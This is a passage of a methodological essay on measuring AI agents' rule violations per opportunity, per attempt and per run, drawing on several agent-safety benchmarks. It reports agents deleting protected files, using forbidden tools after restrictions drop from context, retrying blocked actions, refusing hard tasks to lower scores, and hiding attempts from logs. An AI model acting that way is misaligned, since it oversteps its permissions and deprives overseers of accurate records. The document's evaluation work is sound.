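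### Splitting the raw rate in two

A violation can happen only at an opportunity, so the raw rate at step *t* is the product of two quantities:

*r*ₜ = *q*ₜ × *v*ₜ

Here *q*ₜ is the chance that a violation is possible at step *t*, and *v*ₜ is the chance that one occurs if it is possible. To split a hazard in the same way, an analyst calculates all three quantities using only runs with no violation before step *t*.

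In the earlier example of a 1% hazard, 8 of the 800 runs still at risk broke the rule at step 30. If 40 of the 800 had an opportunity to break it, *q* is 5% and *v* is 20%. The agent breaks the rule at one opportunity in five, so its conduct needs the operator's attention. If 400 had an opportunity, *q* is 50% and *v* is 2%. Taking away a tool that the agent rarely needs might then remove most of the opportunities and most of the risk.

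The raw rate for a whole set of runs is also the share of steps with an opportunity (*q*) times the exposure-based rate (*v*), but averaging *q* and *v* separately across tasks can give the wrong answer. For example, one task might have a *q* of 10% and a *v* of 1%, while another of equal length has a *q* of 90% and a *v* of 5%. The raw rate over both tasks is 2.3%, but multiplying the average *q* by the average *v* gives 1.5%. Dividing all violations by all opportunities gives a *v* of 4.6%, and multiplying that by the overall *q* of 50% gives the correct 2.3%.

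Dividing by every step can give a vehicle a high compliance score even if it breaks a rule every time the rule applies. Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks*, ran their self-driving software in 150 simulated traffic scenes and checked it against 25 rules at every step. They scored each rule as 100% minus the percentage of all steps at which the rule applied and the vehicle broke it, or 1 − *q* × *v* in the notation above. If a stop-sign rule applies at 5 steps out of 200 and the vehicle breaks it at all 5, the vehicle scores 97.5%.

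Hajieghrary and colleagues acknowledge that a rarely applicable rule scores high "almost automatically". They defend the measure by saying that they use it only to compare their software with a replay of the human driver in the same scene, where each rule applies at nearly the same steps for both. This justifies using the scores to tell which driver did better on a rule, but not by how much. If *q* is the same for both drivers, the gap between their scores is *q* times the gap between their values of *v*. For a rule that applies at 2.5% of steps, a gap of 40 percentage points in *v* becomes a gap of one point in the scores.

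The software's average score on 16 safety and traffic rules was only 0.04 points below the human driver's, but a rule that rarely applied could have almost no effect on that average. The software scored between 2.1 and 2.9 points lower than the human driver on three of the rules, which concern the speed limit and the surfaces a vehicle may drive on. The defence is also harder to use for agents that choose their own route through a task, because two agents given the same task may have different opportunities to break a rule.

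### An agent that could break the rule at any turn

An agent that can run shell commands could delete a protected file on any turn. Every turn therefore meets the three conditions, *q* is 1, and the exposure-based rate equals the raw rate. This is correct but not very informative, because 90 turns spent reading documentation count as 90 opportunities even though the agent had no reason to delete a protected file on any of them.

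Swain and Guttmann faced the same difficulty with what they call extraneous acts, which are things a person does that nobody asked for. They regard these acts as the weak point of human reliability analysis because no analyst can anticipate them all. Most of their figures are instead probabilities per demand, meaning for each time the job requires a particular action.

An analyst of AI agents can make a similar division by separating the turns at which the task calls for a decision covered by the rule from those at which the agent has access but the task calls for no such decision. Suppose that 10 turns in a run of 200 involve freeing disk space. The agent deletes one protected file during those turns and another during the remaining 190. The violation rate is 10% for the turns spent freeing space and about 0.5% for the rest. Counting only the 10 turns would miss the second deletion, as well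 as any unexpected act outside them, such as renaming an account to "Alex Turner".

Some researchers narrow the denominator further and count only the steps at which the agent took a relevant action. In the file-locking task, Mouseli and Moayedi divide violations by the number of commands to move or delete a file that was still in its original folder. Without reasoning, Qwen3-8B committed 22 violations in 400 decisions, or 5.5% per decision. But it issued only 44 commands to move or delete such a file, so its rate per relevant command was 50%.

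The narrower rate depends on how willing the agent is to act. Mouseli and Moayedi gave Qwen3.5-9B the same 400 decisions under different conditions. When the model could see its earlier reasoning but did no new reasoning, it broke the rule 5 times and made 24 safe moves of log files. When it reasoned afresh without seeing its earlier reasoning, it broke the rule 4 times and made 67 safe moves. The violation rates per decision are almost equal, at 1.25% and 1%, but dividing by violations plus safe moves gives about 17% and 6%. The model had the same opportunities in both conditions, so the rate per decision is the exposure-based one. The narrower rate describes how reliable the model was once it chose to act, though the counts are too small for a precise comparison.

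Samples in which an agent could have broken a rule but did nothing are opportunities for violation, and excluding them raises the violation rate. *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm* (2026), which tests agents in simulated markets, excludes samples in which the agent took no action. In one setting, GPT-5.4-mini broke a position limit, a cap on how much an agent may hold, in 92% of the remaining samples. If it had acted in only half of all samples, it would have broken the limit in 46% of all samples.

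An agent that refuses a task never reaches the steps at which it could break a rule. *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (2026) leaves such runs out of the denominator, along with technical failures, and notes that this favours models that refuse to start hard tasks. For example, a model might break a rule in 5% of 60 easy tasks and 30% of 40 hard ones, or 15% overall. If it refused every hard task, its rate would fall to 5%, though it would behave no better on the tasks it accepted. The benchmark publishes the number of unanswered runs so that readers can allow for this.

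### Unnoticed options, unseen rules and omissions

A step at which an agent has a forbidden tool available still counts as an opportunity if the agent never considers using it, because whether an agent notices an option is part of its behaviour. *v* is then the chance of noticing the option multiplied by the chance of taking it once noticed. If an agent notices a forbidden shortcut 10% of the time and takes it in half of those cases, *v* is 5%. A more capable model that noticed it 80% of the time and was equally willing to take it would have a *v* of 40%. A low rate can therefore come from limited ability, and it may rise when the developer upgrades the model.

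An agent has no opportunity to misuse information that it has not yet found. Suppose an administrator's password is in a file that the agent has never opened. The agent's opportunities to misuse the password begin on the turn after it reads the file. Until then, it cannot log in as the administrator.

A rule can be in force even if the agent has never seen it. In *Correct Precedents Induce Policy Violations in On-Device LLM Agents*, models worked through queues of ten items, one of which was restricted for a reason that the task prompt did not state, such as the company's duty to preserve a file for a legal case. Each queue holds one opportunity for violation, so a model that mishandled the restricted item in half the queues would have a violation rate of 5% per item and 50% per opportunity.

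Swain and Guttmann define an error as an action outside the limits that the system can tolerate, without implying blame. By that definition, breaking an unseen rule counts as an error. But the rate then partly measures how well an agent guesses what its operator wants, so it shouldn't be pooled with rates for rules that the agent has read. *Unfinished-Bench* (2026) separates such cases by giving each model two matched versions of 194 tasks, one with the rule in an internal document and one with the rule stated by the user, and reporting a violation rate for each version.

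Some rules require an action, and an agent breaks them by not taking it. Suppose an agent must report any failed safety check before it finishes. If a check fails at turn 12 and the run ends at turn 40, the agent has 28 more turns in which to report the failure, but these count as one opportunity for violation because only one report is due. The violation happens when the agent finishes without reporting. If the run instead hits a turn limit at turn 30 with no report made, it is censored, because the agent might still have reported the failure before finishing.

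An omission counts as an opportunity for violation only if the agent could have complied. If a rule required a report and the reporting tool were broken, every agent would fail to comply, whatever its intentions. A payment made without the required approval is easier to date than an omission, because the violation happens when the payment goes through.

### FORGE-BENCH: 1,200 runs with and without an opportunity

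Ying and colleagues varied opportunity directly in a simulated workplace that they call FORGE-BENCH. Five models worked on six kinds of legitimate task, such as sorting a mailbox or preparing a software release. The researchers switched three factors on or off independently:

- Goal pressure added urgency to the instructions, such as an approaching deadline.
- Missing constraints meant that, partway through the run, the scaffold replaced the conversation so far with a summary that kept the goal but left out the restrictions.
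- Opportunity meant that, after the agent had completed the permitted steps, the simulator offered it a tool that could cross the boundary.

In the mailbox task, the instructions told the agent to list messages and wait for confirmation before deleting any. After the summary dropped that instruction, one agent deleted three messages. The agent always had a permitted way to proceed, and the restrictions still applied when it could no longer see them. Ying and colleagues counted a violation only if an unauthorized action had an effect outside the agent, so blocked attempts did not count.

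The three factors give eight conditions. Each of the five models attempted each of the six tasks five times per condition, which makes 150 runs per condition and 1,200 in total. This table gives the share of runs with a violation. The figures for normal and high pressure in the second row are calculated from the published totals.

| Constraints | Opportunity | Normal pressure | High pressure | Both |
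|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible | No | 0% | 0% | 0% (0 of 300) |
| Visible | Yes | 8.7% | 10.0% | 9.3% (28 of 300) |
| Missing | No | 0% | 0% | 0% (0 of 300) |
| Missing | Yes | 49.3% | 60.7% | 55.0% (165 of 300) |

The 193 violations amount to 16.1% of all 1,200 runs and 32.2% of the 600 runs with an opportunity. The first figure is half the second because Ying and colleagues gave half the runs an opportunity. If they had included 1,800 runs without an opportunity instead of 600, the same behaviour would have given an overall rate of 8.0%. They also caution that their pooled rates for each model are not estimates for real deployments.

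The zeros follow from the design. In the conditions without an opportunity, the simulator offered no unauthorized action that could take effect, so no agent could have committed a violation. These 600 runs confirm that the simulator worked as intended, but they do not measure the models' restraint.

Ying and colleagues also report that missing constraints and opportunity have a much larger effect together than the sum of their separate effects, with an interaction of 45.7 percentage points. Missing constraints cannot raise the violation rate when violations are impossible, so this figure is the difference between 55.0% and 9.3%. It is good evidence that agents behave worse when they can no longer see a restriction, but the 600 runs with an opportunity would have provided the same evidence on their own.

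Including the other 600 runs also halves the apparent effect of goal pressure. Pressure raised the violation rate by 3.2 percentage points across all runs and by 6.3 points among runs with an opportunity for violation. When the constraints were also missing, pressure raised the rate by 11.4 points. That effect varied by model, from an increase of 26.6 points for GPT-5.6 Luna to a decrease of 6.7 points for MiniMax M2.7.

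Even among runs with an opportunity, the rate was 78% in a task where agents had to recover a missing file and 4% in one where they could tamper with an evaluation record. The published totals also imply that all 28 violations with visible constraints came from three of the five models. An exposure-based rate still depends on which opportunities the researchers chose to create.

In a follow-up, the five models worked on ten new kinds of task, all under high pressure and with an opportunity to violate the constraints. They committed violations in 62% of 250 runs when the summary left out the constraints and in none of 250 when the constraints stayed visible. Ying and colleagues then tested the four tasks with the highest violation rates using summaries that kept the constraints. The agents committed no violations in 100 runs, compared with a rate of 87% when the summaries left the constraints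 out. The violations therefore resulted from losing the constraints rather than from shortening the conversation.

Under high pressure, agents that could see the constraints still committed violations in 15 of 150 runs on the original six tasks, compared with none of 250 runs on the ten new ones.

FORGE-BENCH calculates its rates per run, not per turn. In one follow-up run, an agent inspected a failed software deployment and then ran a check, which also failed. The simulator then offered it, for the first time, a tool for changing the live system, and the agent used the tool without permission in its third turn. That run had one violation in three turns, but also one violation in one opportunity.

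Whether an agent has an opportunity for a violation also depends on the rule. The simulator logged whether agents skipped a required check, confirmation or wait, and they did so in 30.6% of the 1,200 runs. In many of these runs, the agent had no tool for crossing the boundary but could still leave out a required step.

### Using opportunities in the GHOST bound

Shen and colleagues proved that the chance of a violation during a run is at least 1 − (1 − ε)^*n*, where *n* is the number of opportunities and ε is the minimum chance of a violation at each one. Suppose ε is 1% and a run has 200 turns, 10 of which are opportunities. The chance of a violation is then at least 9.6%. Setting *n* to 200 would give 87% instead, because it would include a 1% risk at each of the 190 turns where the agent could not break the rule.

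The number of opportunities often differs between runs, and using the average in the formula can overstate the minimum share of runs that contain a violation. If ε is 10% and every run has 10 opportunities, at least 65% of runs will contain a violation. If half the runs have 20 opportunities and the other half have none, the average is still 10, but the minimum falls to 44%.

An average violation rate can't replace ε either, because ε must hold for every history without a violation. In the earlier example of one faulty installation in twenty, the overall rate was 5% per task, but the largest valid ε was zero because the other installations carried no risk.

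Shen and colleagues also consider an agent that becomes less reliable as its context grows. If the risk is at least ε₀ at every opportunity once the context passes a certain length, the same formula applies to the opportunities after that point. Continuing the conversation without further opportunities adds no risk of a violation. They say that a growing context may raise the risk, and they assume the minimum risk in their proof.

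### What zero violations prove

Suppose an agent works for 10,000 turns, could break a rule in 50 of them, and never does. The raw rate and the exposure-based rate are both zero, but the raw rate is based on 10,000 turns and the exposure-based rate on only 50.

A 95% upper limit is the highest violation rate that would still leave a 5% chance of seeing no violations. If the rate per opportunity is *p* and opportunities are independent, the chance of no violations in 50 opportunities is (1 − *p*)^50. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives *p* = 5.8%. Dividing 3 by the number of trials approximates this limit, giving 6% per opportunity and 0.03% per turn.

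The limit per turn is about 200 times lower than the limit per opportunity because only one turn in 200 was an opportunity. The operator can use it to predict violations only if future work has the same share of opportunities. Suppose the agent's next job has 1,000 turns and 500 opportunities. With the limit of 0.03% per turn, the chance of a violation would appear to be at most 26%. At 5.8% per opportunity, which the test could not rule out, a violation would be almost certain.

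The upper limit also depends on whether the opportunities are independent. If the 50 opportunities came from five runs of ten each, and an agent that behaved well at the start of a run always did so until the end, the test would contain only five independent observations, and the upper limit would be 45% per run. Fifty opportunities spread over 50 runs of different tasks would be much stronger evidence.

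Showing that the violation rate is below 0.1% per opportunity takes about 3,000 independent opportunities without a violation. If only one turn in 200 is an opportunity, that means 600,000 turns of ordinary work. Researchers need far fewer turns if they design tasks that each contain an opportunity, as Ying and colleagues did, but agents may behave differently in designed tasks than in ordinary work.

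The FORGE-BENCH follow-up found no violations in 250 runs with visible constraints, which gives an upper limit of 1.2% on the violation rate per run if the runs are independent. For any one of the ten tasks, which had 25 runs each, the limit is 11%. No agent could have committed a violation in the 600 runs without an opportunity, so the lower limit of 0.5% that the same calculation would give for them is not stronger evidence of compliance.

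## Opportunities, attempts and completed violations

A count of zero violations can mean that an agent never tried to break a rule, or that it tried often and something stopped it every time. To tell these cases apart, researchers have to count attempts as well as completed violations. An attempt is an action that would be a violation if it went through, whether or not anything blocks it.

For example, a support agent receives 200 requests for refunds of more than $500, none with the manager approval the rules require. It tries to pay 40 of them. The payment system rejects 30 and pays the other 10.

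| Rate | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts per opportunity | 40 ÷ 200 | 20% |
| Completed violations per attempt | 10 ÷ 40 | 25% |
| Completed violations per opportunity | 10 ÷ 200 | 5% |

An agent with no payment checks that tried to pay only 5% of the requests would also complete violations at 5% of its opportunities. If the checks on the agent in the table failed, its rate would rise to 20%, while the unchecked agent's rate would stay at 5%.

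The 200 opportunities include requests that the payment system would have rejected, because the agent could still try to pay them.

### The chance of trying and the chance of getting through

Bouke writes the hazard of a completed violation at a given step as

*e* = *a* × *b*

Here *a* is the chance that the agent makes an out-of-scope attempt at that step, and *b* is the chance that the environment lets the attempt through. Both apply to runs that are still going and share the same history. Bouke calls every step an "attempt", so *a* is a rate per step, not per opportunity. If one step in ten offers an opportunity and the agent tries to use 20% of those opportunities, *a* is 2%.

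A blocked attempt doesn't end the run in this model, so the agent can try again. With *a* at 20% and *b* at 10%, the hazard is 2% per step. Over 50 steps, the chance of at least one completed violation is 64%, even though the environment blocks nine attempts in ten.

Bouke cautions against reading the formula as a causal split between agent and environment, because the agent's attempts depend on its tools and the results of its earlier attempts, and the chance that an attempt succeeds depends on which action the agent chooses. If an operator blocks large payments, the agent might give up, which lowers *a*, or switch to small payments that nobody checks, which raises *b*. Halving *b* for one kind of action therefore does not necessarily halve *e*.

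To illustrate the formula, Bouke cites *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (Yu, Carroll and Bentley, 2026). The researchers tested two models in a simulated bank that limited each transfer to $1,000 and banned splitting larger sums. In one setting, the software blocked prohibited transfers and the researchers counted attempts. In another, the software allowed these transfers and the researchers counted completed violations. They report that, on tasks that required some arithmetic first, Llama 3.1 attempted a violation in 82% of cases and completed one in 41%.

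These figures describe separate settings, one designed to block every prohibited transfer and one designed to allow them all. Bouke treats them as *a* and *a* × *b* from the same runs, which would make *b* 50%. Yu and colleagues attribute a low completion rate in the setting without blocks to blocking, which cannot be the cause there.

The published totals suggest that the 41% completion rate is half the 82% attempt rate only because half the runs counted were blocked and could not contain a completed violation. The study's 1,500 runs consist of 50 for each combination of model, type of prompt and setting. A rate of 41% is impossible with 50 runs, since 20 would be 40% and 21 would be 42%. The stated sample for this comparison is 100, which matches the blocked and unblocked runs combined. If 82 of those 100 runs contained an attempt and 41 contained a completed violation, all 41 completions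 must have come from the 50 unblocked runs. The completion rate in the unblocked runs would then be 82%, the same as the attempt rate.

Bouke also cites an experiment by Ivanov in which one model attempted a prohibited action in 23 of 25 runs and succeeded in 3. Counted by run, *a* is 92%, *b* is 13% and *e* is 12%. An evaluation that recorded only completed violations would have reported only the 12%. An attempt can fail because the agent lacks the skill to carry it out, so the low *b* doesn't necessarily mean that the barriers were strong.

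### Retries and unfinished goals

An agent that keeps retrying a blocked action can produce many attempts from one opportunity. *Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 coding agents under restrictions on network access, file changes and administrator rights. The agents weren't told about the restrictions, so these blocked actions are not evidence that an agent knowingly broke a rule.

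Under the strictest settings, 675 of 2,051 runs contained at least one blocked action. Network blocks occurred in 500 runs and blocks on administrator rights in 283, a ratio of less than two to one. But runs with network blocks averaged 10.5 of them, while runs with blocks on administrator rights averaged 1.4, so counting blocked actions rather than runs raises the ratio to about 13 to one.

An analyst who wants to know how often agents try to cross a boundary should count a series of retries as one attempt. The number of retries still matters for risk, since each retry is another chance for the barrier to fail.

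An agent can also complete a violation without achieving the harm it was asked to do. In *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) gave agents harmful requests, with and without reusable instructions for ordinary tasks. Of 151 runs that were safe without the instructions, 50 contained a violation with them. In 24 of those 50, the agent never achieved the harmful goal. On one set of computer tasks, a check before each tool call cut the share of runs that achieved the goal from 55% to 3%, but 20% of runs still contained a completed violation. Counting only achieved goals would have missed most of the remaining violations.

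### The file-locking experiment

In Mouseli and Moayedi's file-locking task, an agent manages three log files and a report, each of which may be locked. It must move every unlocked log file from one folder to another, never touch a locked file, and leave the report locked at the end. It issues one command per turn and has at most eight turns.

The agent sees every file's lock status at the start. After its second, fourth and sixth commands, a background job toggles the lock on a random file and reports which file changed, but not whether it is now locked. The agent can work this out from the history or use a turn to check.

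Mouseli and Moayedi divide the number of violations by the number of "eligible attempts", which are commands to move or delete a file still in its original folder. These include permitted moves, so "eligible commands" is a clearer name. A violation is an eligible command aimed at a locked file. The system refuses all such commands, so every violation in this experiment is a blocked attempt and *b* is zero.

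Without reasoning, 22.8% of Qwen3-8B's eligible commands were violations. With reasoning, the rate was between 1.4% and 2.3%, depending on how much of the model's earlier reasoning stayed in context. For Qwen3.5-9B, the rate was 15.2% without reasoning and between 3.4% and 4.8% with it. This table compares runs without reasoning to runs in which the model reasoned at each turn but none of its earlier reasoning stayed in context.

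| | Eligible commands per run | Violations per eligible command | Violations per 100 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, no reasoning | 1.14 | 22.8% | 26 |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning | 1.47 | 1.9% | 2.8 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, no reasoning | 1.58 | 15.2% | 24 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, reasoning | 1.38 | 4.8% | 6.7 |

Reasoning greatly reduced violations both per eligible command and per run, but the choice of denominator changes how the models compare. Without reasoning, Qwen3-8B's violation rate was 50% higher than Qwen3.5-9B's per eligible command but only 8% higher per run, because Qwen3.5-9B issued more eligible commands.

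### When an accurate table makes the rates disagree

The two denominators can even lead to opposite conclusions. Mouseli and Moayedi also ran their 400 saved decisions without reasoning, once unchanged and once with an accurate table of every file's location and lock status just before the command. These are the results for Qwen3-8B.

| | Without the table | With the table |
|---|---|---|
| Commands that checked a lock | 155 | 18 |
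| Eligible commands | 43 | 101 |
| Violations | 21 | 32 |
| Violations per eligible command | 49% | 32% |
| Violations per 100 decisions | 5.3 | 8.0 |

With the table, the model checked less and moved files more. It issued more than twice as many eligible commands, and although a larger share of them were permitted, violations per 100 decisions rose by 2.8 (95% interval 0.5 to 5.1). For Qwen3.5-9B, the violation rate per eligible command fell from 40% to 16%, but the number of violations fell only from 21 to 20.

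The rate per decision is the right measure for someone who wants to protect locked files, because Qwen3-8B tried to move or delete them about 50% more often with the table. But the table also made the model more reliable when it acted, and permitted eligible commands rose from 22 to 69.

### Counting every file at every turn

Dividing by eligible commands does not give an exposure-based rate, because some of those commands, such as moving an unlocked file, cannot break the rule. Mouseli and Moayedi came closer to such a rate with another count, in which they treated each file in the original folder at each turn as an opportunity to act and calculated how often the agent moved or deleted locked and unlocked files.

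Reasoning still helped under this count. Without reasoning, Qwen3-8B acted on unlocked files about 9 times as often as on locked ones when the lock had stayed as stated at the start, and about 3 times as often when the background job had switched it. With reasoning, these ratios were above 100 and 11, respectively.

The new count also shows that the improvement came from two changes. Agents that reasoned moved unlocked files more often and locked files less often. The rate per eligible command cannot distinguish these changes because either one lowers it.

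Mouseli and Moayedi note that even these opportunities depend on the agent's earlier commands. A file no longer counts once the agent has moved it. The agent can also add opportunities by locking a log file, which the rules allow. Qwen3-8B issued such a command 0.4 times per run on average without reasoning, and almost never with reasoning. An agent that locks a file and then leaves it alone for four turns adds four opportunities without a violation. A rate of one violation in 10 opportunities would fall to one in 14, although the agent has only made its own task harder.

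### The objection that agents shape their opportunities

The main objection to exposure-based rates is that an agent's choices affect the denominator. Agents can seek, avoid or create opportunities, and dividing by opportunities removes this conduct from the rate. In this hypothetical comparison, agents A and B do the same tasks, but B also searches for passwords that its work doesn't require.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
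|---|---|---|
| Opportunities to misuse a password, per run | 2 | 20 |
| Violations per opportunity | 10% | 2% |
| Violations per run | 0.2 | 0.4 |

Agent B looks safer because its violation rate per opportunity is one-fifth as high, but it commits twice as many violations. Its searches produce 18 of its 20 opportunities, though the searches themselves may not break any rule.

Avoidance can hide good conduct and leave a test with little evidence. In *Low Reasoning Effort Is Enough for Routine Office Work by Language-Model Agents*, Xu and Wu (2026) gave queues of office work to two versions of GPT-5.6. Each queue included one item that the agent could complete with a forbidden tool but not within the rules, so it was required to set the item aside. The environment recorded no accepted use of the tool in 840 runs.

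In 483 of those runs, a message told the agent that using the tool would count towards its target. But in all except 30, the agent had already set the item aside and could no longer use the tool on it. If every run counts as an opportunity, because the tool was available at the start, the 95% upper limit on the violation rate is 0.4%. If only the 30 runs in which the agent could still use the tool after the message count, the limit is 9.5%. Counting only those 30 gives the agents no credit for setting the item aside promptly in other runs, but counting every run includes many in which the agent never had the message and a usable tool at the same time.

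The 30 runs were also unevenly split between reasoning levels, with 28 at the models' maximum level and only two at the low level. Xu and Wu conclude that a low level is enough for such work, but two runs without a violation are compatible with a true violation rate as high as 78% at that level.

### Three replies

One reply is to publish the number of opportunities per run beside the rate. Multiplying the two gives the violations per run, which shows that agent B does more harm despite its lower rate. It also helps to separate the opportunities that came with the task from those the agent produced. Suppose half of B's violations involve the two passwords that its task supplied. Its rate for those is 10%, the same as A's, and all of its additional violations come from the 18 extra opportunities.

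Researchers can also fix the opportunities by design. Mouseli and Moayedi used their saved histories to give every condition the same 400 decisions. However, a saved history cannot show how often an agent would reach one of these decisions by its own choices.

Zhang, Kweon and Han (2026), in *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?*, instead script what the user asks. Their agent carries out a project under instructions to perform each step only once unless the user explicitly orders a repeat. At a "trap turn", the user mentions a finished step again without ordering a repeat, so every agent that has finished the step gets the same chance to repeat it wrongly. In one example, the agent repeated the step even though an accurate checklist marked it as done, much as Qwen3-8B moved files that the table listed as locked.

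Agents can still avoid an opportunity for violation that was built into a test. In the simulated workplace of Ying and colleagues, an agent that stops early to consult its operator may never see the forbidden tool. Their published rates include every run assigned an opportunity, which keeps the conditions comparable. If 30 of 150 such runs stopped early and 60 of the other 120 contained a violation, the rate would be 40% across all assigned runs. It would be 50% across the runs that reached the tool, but that figure leaves out the agents that avoided the opportunity by stopping early.

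The remaining reply is to define opportunities as events in the environment that the agent cannot influence. For a support agent, these could be large refund requests that customers send on a fixed schedule. For agents A and B, they would be the two passwords supplied with each task. A's rate would then be 10% and B's 20%, so B's searches would count against it. Such a rate can exceed 100%, because an agent may commit several violations per event.

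It is safer to compare agents that choose their own route through a task by violations per run or per scheduled event than by violations per opportunity, because their choices can change the number of opportunities. The rate per opportunity is more useful for comparing conditions at a fixed decision point, where the agent's earlier choices cannot affect that number.

### What a log must record

Most evaluations don't record enough to separate attempts from completed violations. In Bouke's audit, only 23 of 102 evaluations made the distinction at all, and only 11 made it fully. Incident reports have a similar gap. In 20 of the 22 incidents Bouke examined, the agent's action had an effect outside its permitted scope, but the reports did not give the number of earlier failed attempts, so neither *a* nor *b* can be estimated from them.

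A log of completed violations is especially uninformative when the barriers work. Zhang, Kweon and Han tested a gate that refuses to book a step that is already finished, cancelled or not yet allowed. They calculated that an agent that tried to book every request, with no memory of earlier work, would score 100% if the gate had a correct record of the project. Only the gate's log of refused bookings could show how often such an agent tries to break the rules.

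Bouke proposes a minimum log with one row per step. Each row identifies the run, task, model and step, and records whether the agent continued normally, made a blocked attempt, caused an out-of-scope effect or ended the run. It also records any attempt to stop and whether the scaffold allowed it. The log marks runs that reach their limit as censored.

These fields are enough to estimate *a* and *b* per step, but not the rate per opportunity. A step at which the agent ignores a forbidden tool looks the same as one at which it has no such tool, since both count as normal continuation. To calculate the rates in this section, a log also needs:

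- the rules in force at each step, and whether the agent had seen them
- the tools and permissions the agent had, and any relevant information it had found
- whether the environment would have carried out a forbidden action
- whether the opportunity came with the task or resulted from the agent's own actions
- every blocked request, the reason for the block, and a link to any earlier try at the same thing

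Incomplete logs reduce the number of usable runs. The design of Davidovich and colleagues implies 3,204 runs under their strictest settings, but they counted blocked actions only in the 2,051 runs whose records were verifiably complete. An agent that hides its attempts causes a worse problem, because it makes the estimates of both *a* and *e* too low.

### Who should label opportunities

A program should label opportunities wherever the environment's state determines them. In the file-locking task, replaying the commands reproduces every lock and location exactly, so nobody has to judge whether a file was locked at a given turn. The agent is a poor labeller because it cannot report an option it failed to notice.

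Identifying some opportunities requires judgement, such as whether a task called for a decision about deleting files. The people or models labelling these opportunities should not see what the agent did next, because they could easily miss opportunities that a violation would have made obvious. If an agent commits violations at 10 of 100 opportunities, and the labellers find those 10 but only half of the other 90, the measured rate is 10 in 55, or about 18%, instead of 10%.

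Ying and colleagues use a similar safeguard when they label violations. A program checks whether an unauthorized action changed the environment, a language model judges the run without seeing the program's result, and people review any disagreement. The judge is a separate copy of one of the five models under test, so it could share that model's blind spots, but the program's label is primary.

Two people should independently label the cases that a program can't decide, and publish how often they agree. Bouke's two coders agreed only about three quarters of the time on yes-or-no questions such as whether an evaluation separates blocked attempts from completed ones. Judging whether an agent could have broken a rule at a particular step may well be harder.

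## How late opportunities can look like escalation

A log that marks opportunities for violation also shows where in a run they occur, which is often late. When they occur late, the violation rate per turn rises towards the end of the run, even if the agent is no more likely to break the rule when given an opportunity than it was at the start.

In the invented example of 1,000 runs, each run had 40 turns and four opportunities to break the rule, and the agent broke it at 2% of those opportunities regardless of what it had done before. Suppose one opportunity always comes in turns 21–30 and the other three in turns 31–40.

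| Turns | Opportunities | Violations | Rate per turn | Rate per opportunity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 0 | 0 | 0% | – |
| 11–20 | 0 | 0 | 0% | – |
| 21–30 | 1,000 | 20 | 0.2% | 2% |
| 31–40 | 3,000 | 60 | 0.6% | 2% |

In the formula *r* = *q* × *v*, only *q*, the share of turns with an opportunity, has changed.

### What a regression would find

An analyst might fit a logistic regression to these 40,000 turns, with turn number as the only predictor. If the opportunities fall evenly within each block of ten turns, the odds of a violation appear to rise by about 14% per turn, or nearly fourfold every ten turns. The estimate is about eight standard errors above zero, so chance is not a plausible explanation. A supervisor can rely on this trend to decide when to watch the agent, but it does not mean that the agent's conduct gets worse.

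No violation can happen without an opportunity, so if the model includes a variable for opportunity, that variable's estimated effect grows without limit, and the software may report an enormous number or fail to converge. The simplest remedy is to drop the turns without an opportunity. Among the 4,000 that remain, the violation rate is 2% in both blocks and the effect of turn number disappears.

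Those 4,000 opportunities still leave a lot of uncertainty. With 20 violations in one block and 60 in the other, the 95% interval for the ratio of the two rates runs from about 0.6 to 1.7, so the analyst could easily miss a real 50% increase. The data also don't show how the agent would have acted in turns 1–20.

If the agent could break the rule on any turn, this remedy changes the result only if the analyst limits the count to turns when the task called for a decision the rule covers.

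### Why opportunities come late

Agents usually inspect things before they change, publish, pay for or delete them. *DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that locates an internal file, moves it into a workspace folder and later creates a public link to it. Only the link exposes the file, and the agent had to find the file before it could create the link.

Some tools become available only after earlier steps, as in FORGE-BENCH, where the simulator offered the forbidden tool once the agent had completed the permitted ones. Some rules can be broken only at the end of a run, such as a rule against false final reports. Similarly, an agent breaks a duty to disclose a failed check only when it finishes without disclosing it.

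Long runs also use up resources such as disk space, and a full disk gives an agent a reason to delete files. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that ran out of disk space while building a project. It deleted the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of a long-running experiment.

Late turns also come from a different mix of tasks than early ones, because the short runs have already ended. Suppose half of all runs are 10-turn searches that involve no payments. The other half are 40-turn bookkeeping jobs in which one turn in ten offers a chance to pay an invoice without approval, and the agent takes 2% of those chances. The violation rate across all runs doubles from 0.1% per turn in turns 1–10 to 0.2% in turns 11–40 only because the searches have ended.

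Dividing by opportunities does not always solve this problem. If both kinds of task offered opportunities equally often, but the agent took 1% of them in short tasks and 4% in long ones, the rate per opportunity would rise from 2.5% in turns 1–10 to 4% afterwards. To avoid this, the analyst has to compare early and late turns from the same tasks.

### Where unsafe actions fall in recorded runs

There is little evidence on where violations fall within trajectories. Rahman and colleagues studied 2,518 runs in software engineering, computer use and bioinformatics. They used a keyword scan to find possible unsafe actions and had AI models judge each one in the context of the full run. They found 65 unsafe actions, most of them destructive operations on files, data or databases. None was necessary for the task, and 75% were irreversible. Rahman and colleagues write that many happened under pressure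 late in a long run, as the context filled up and the agent tried to free resources.

Both escalation and late opportunities could explain this pattern. Even if an agent is just as careful as it was at turn 5, running out of space gives it a new reason to delete files. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to know how often agents faced a similar shortage earlier in a run and deleted nothing they shouldn't have. Even then, 65 actions would be a small sample for estimating a rate at each stage of a run.

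The same study has much more data on task errors, which do not necessarily break a rule. The first error in its failed runs came at widely varying steps. Setup errors, such as assuming a tool was installed, clustered early, while the late steps contained many errors in checking the work or declaring it finished. Opportunity alone could produce this pattern, because agents set up their tools at the start and check their work at the end.

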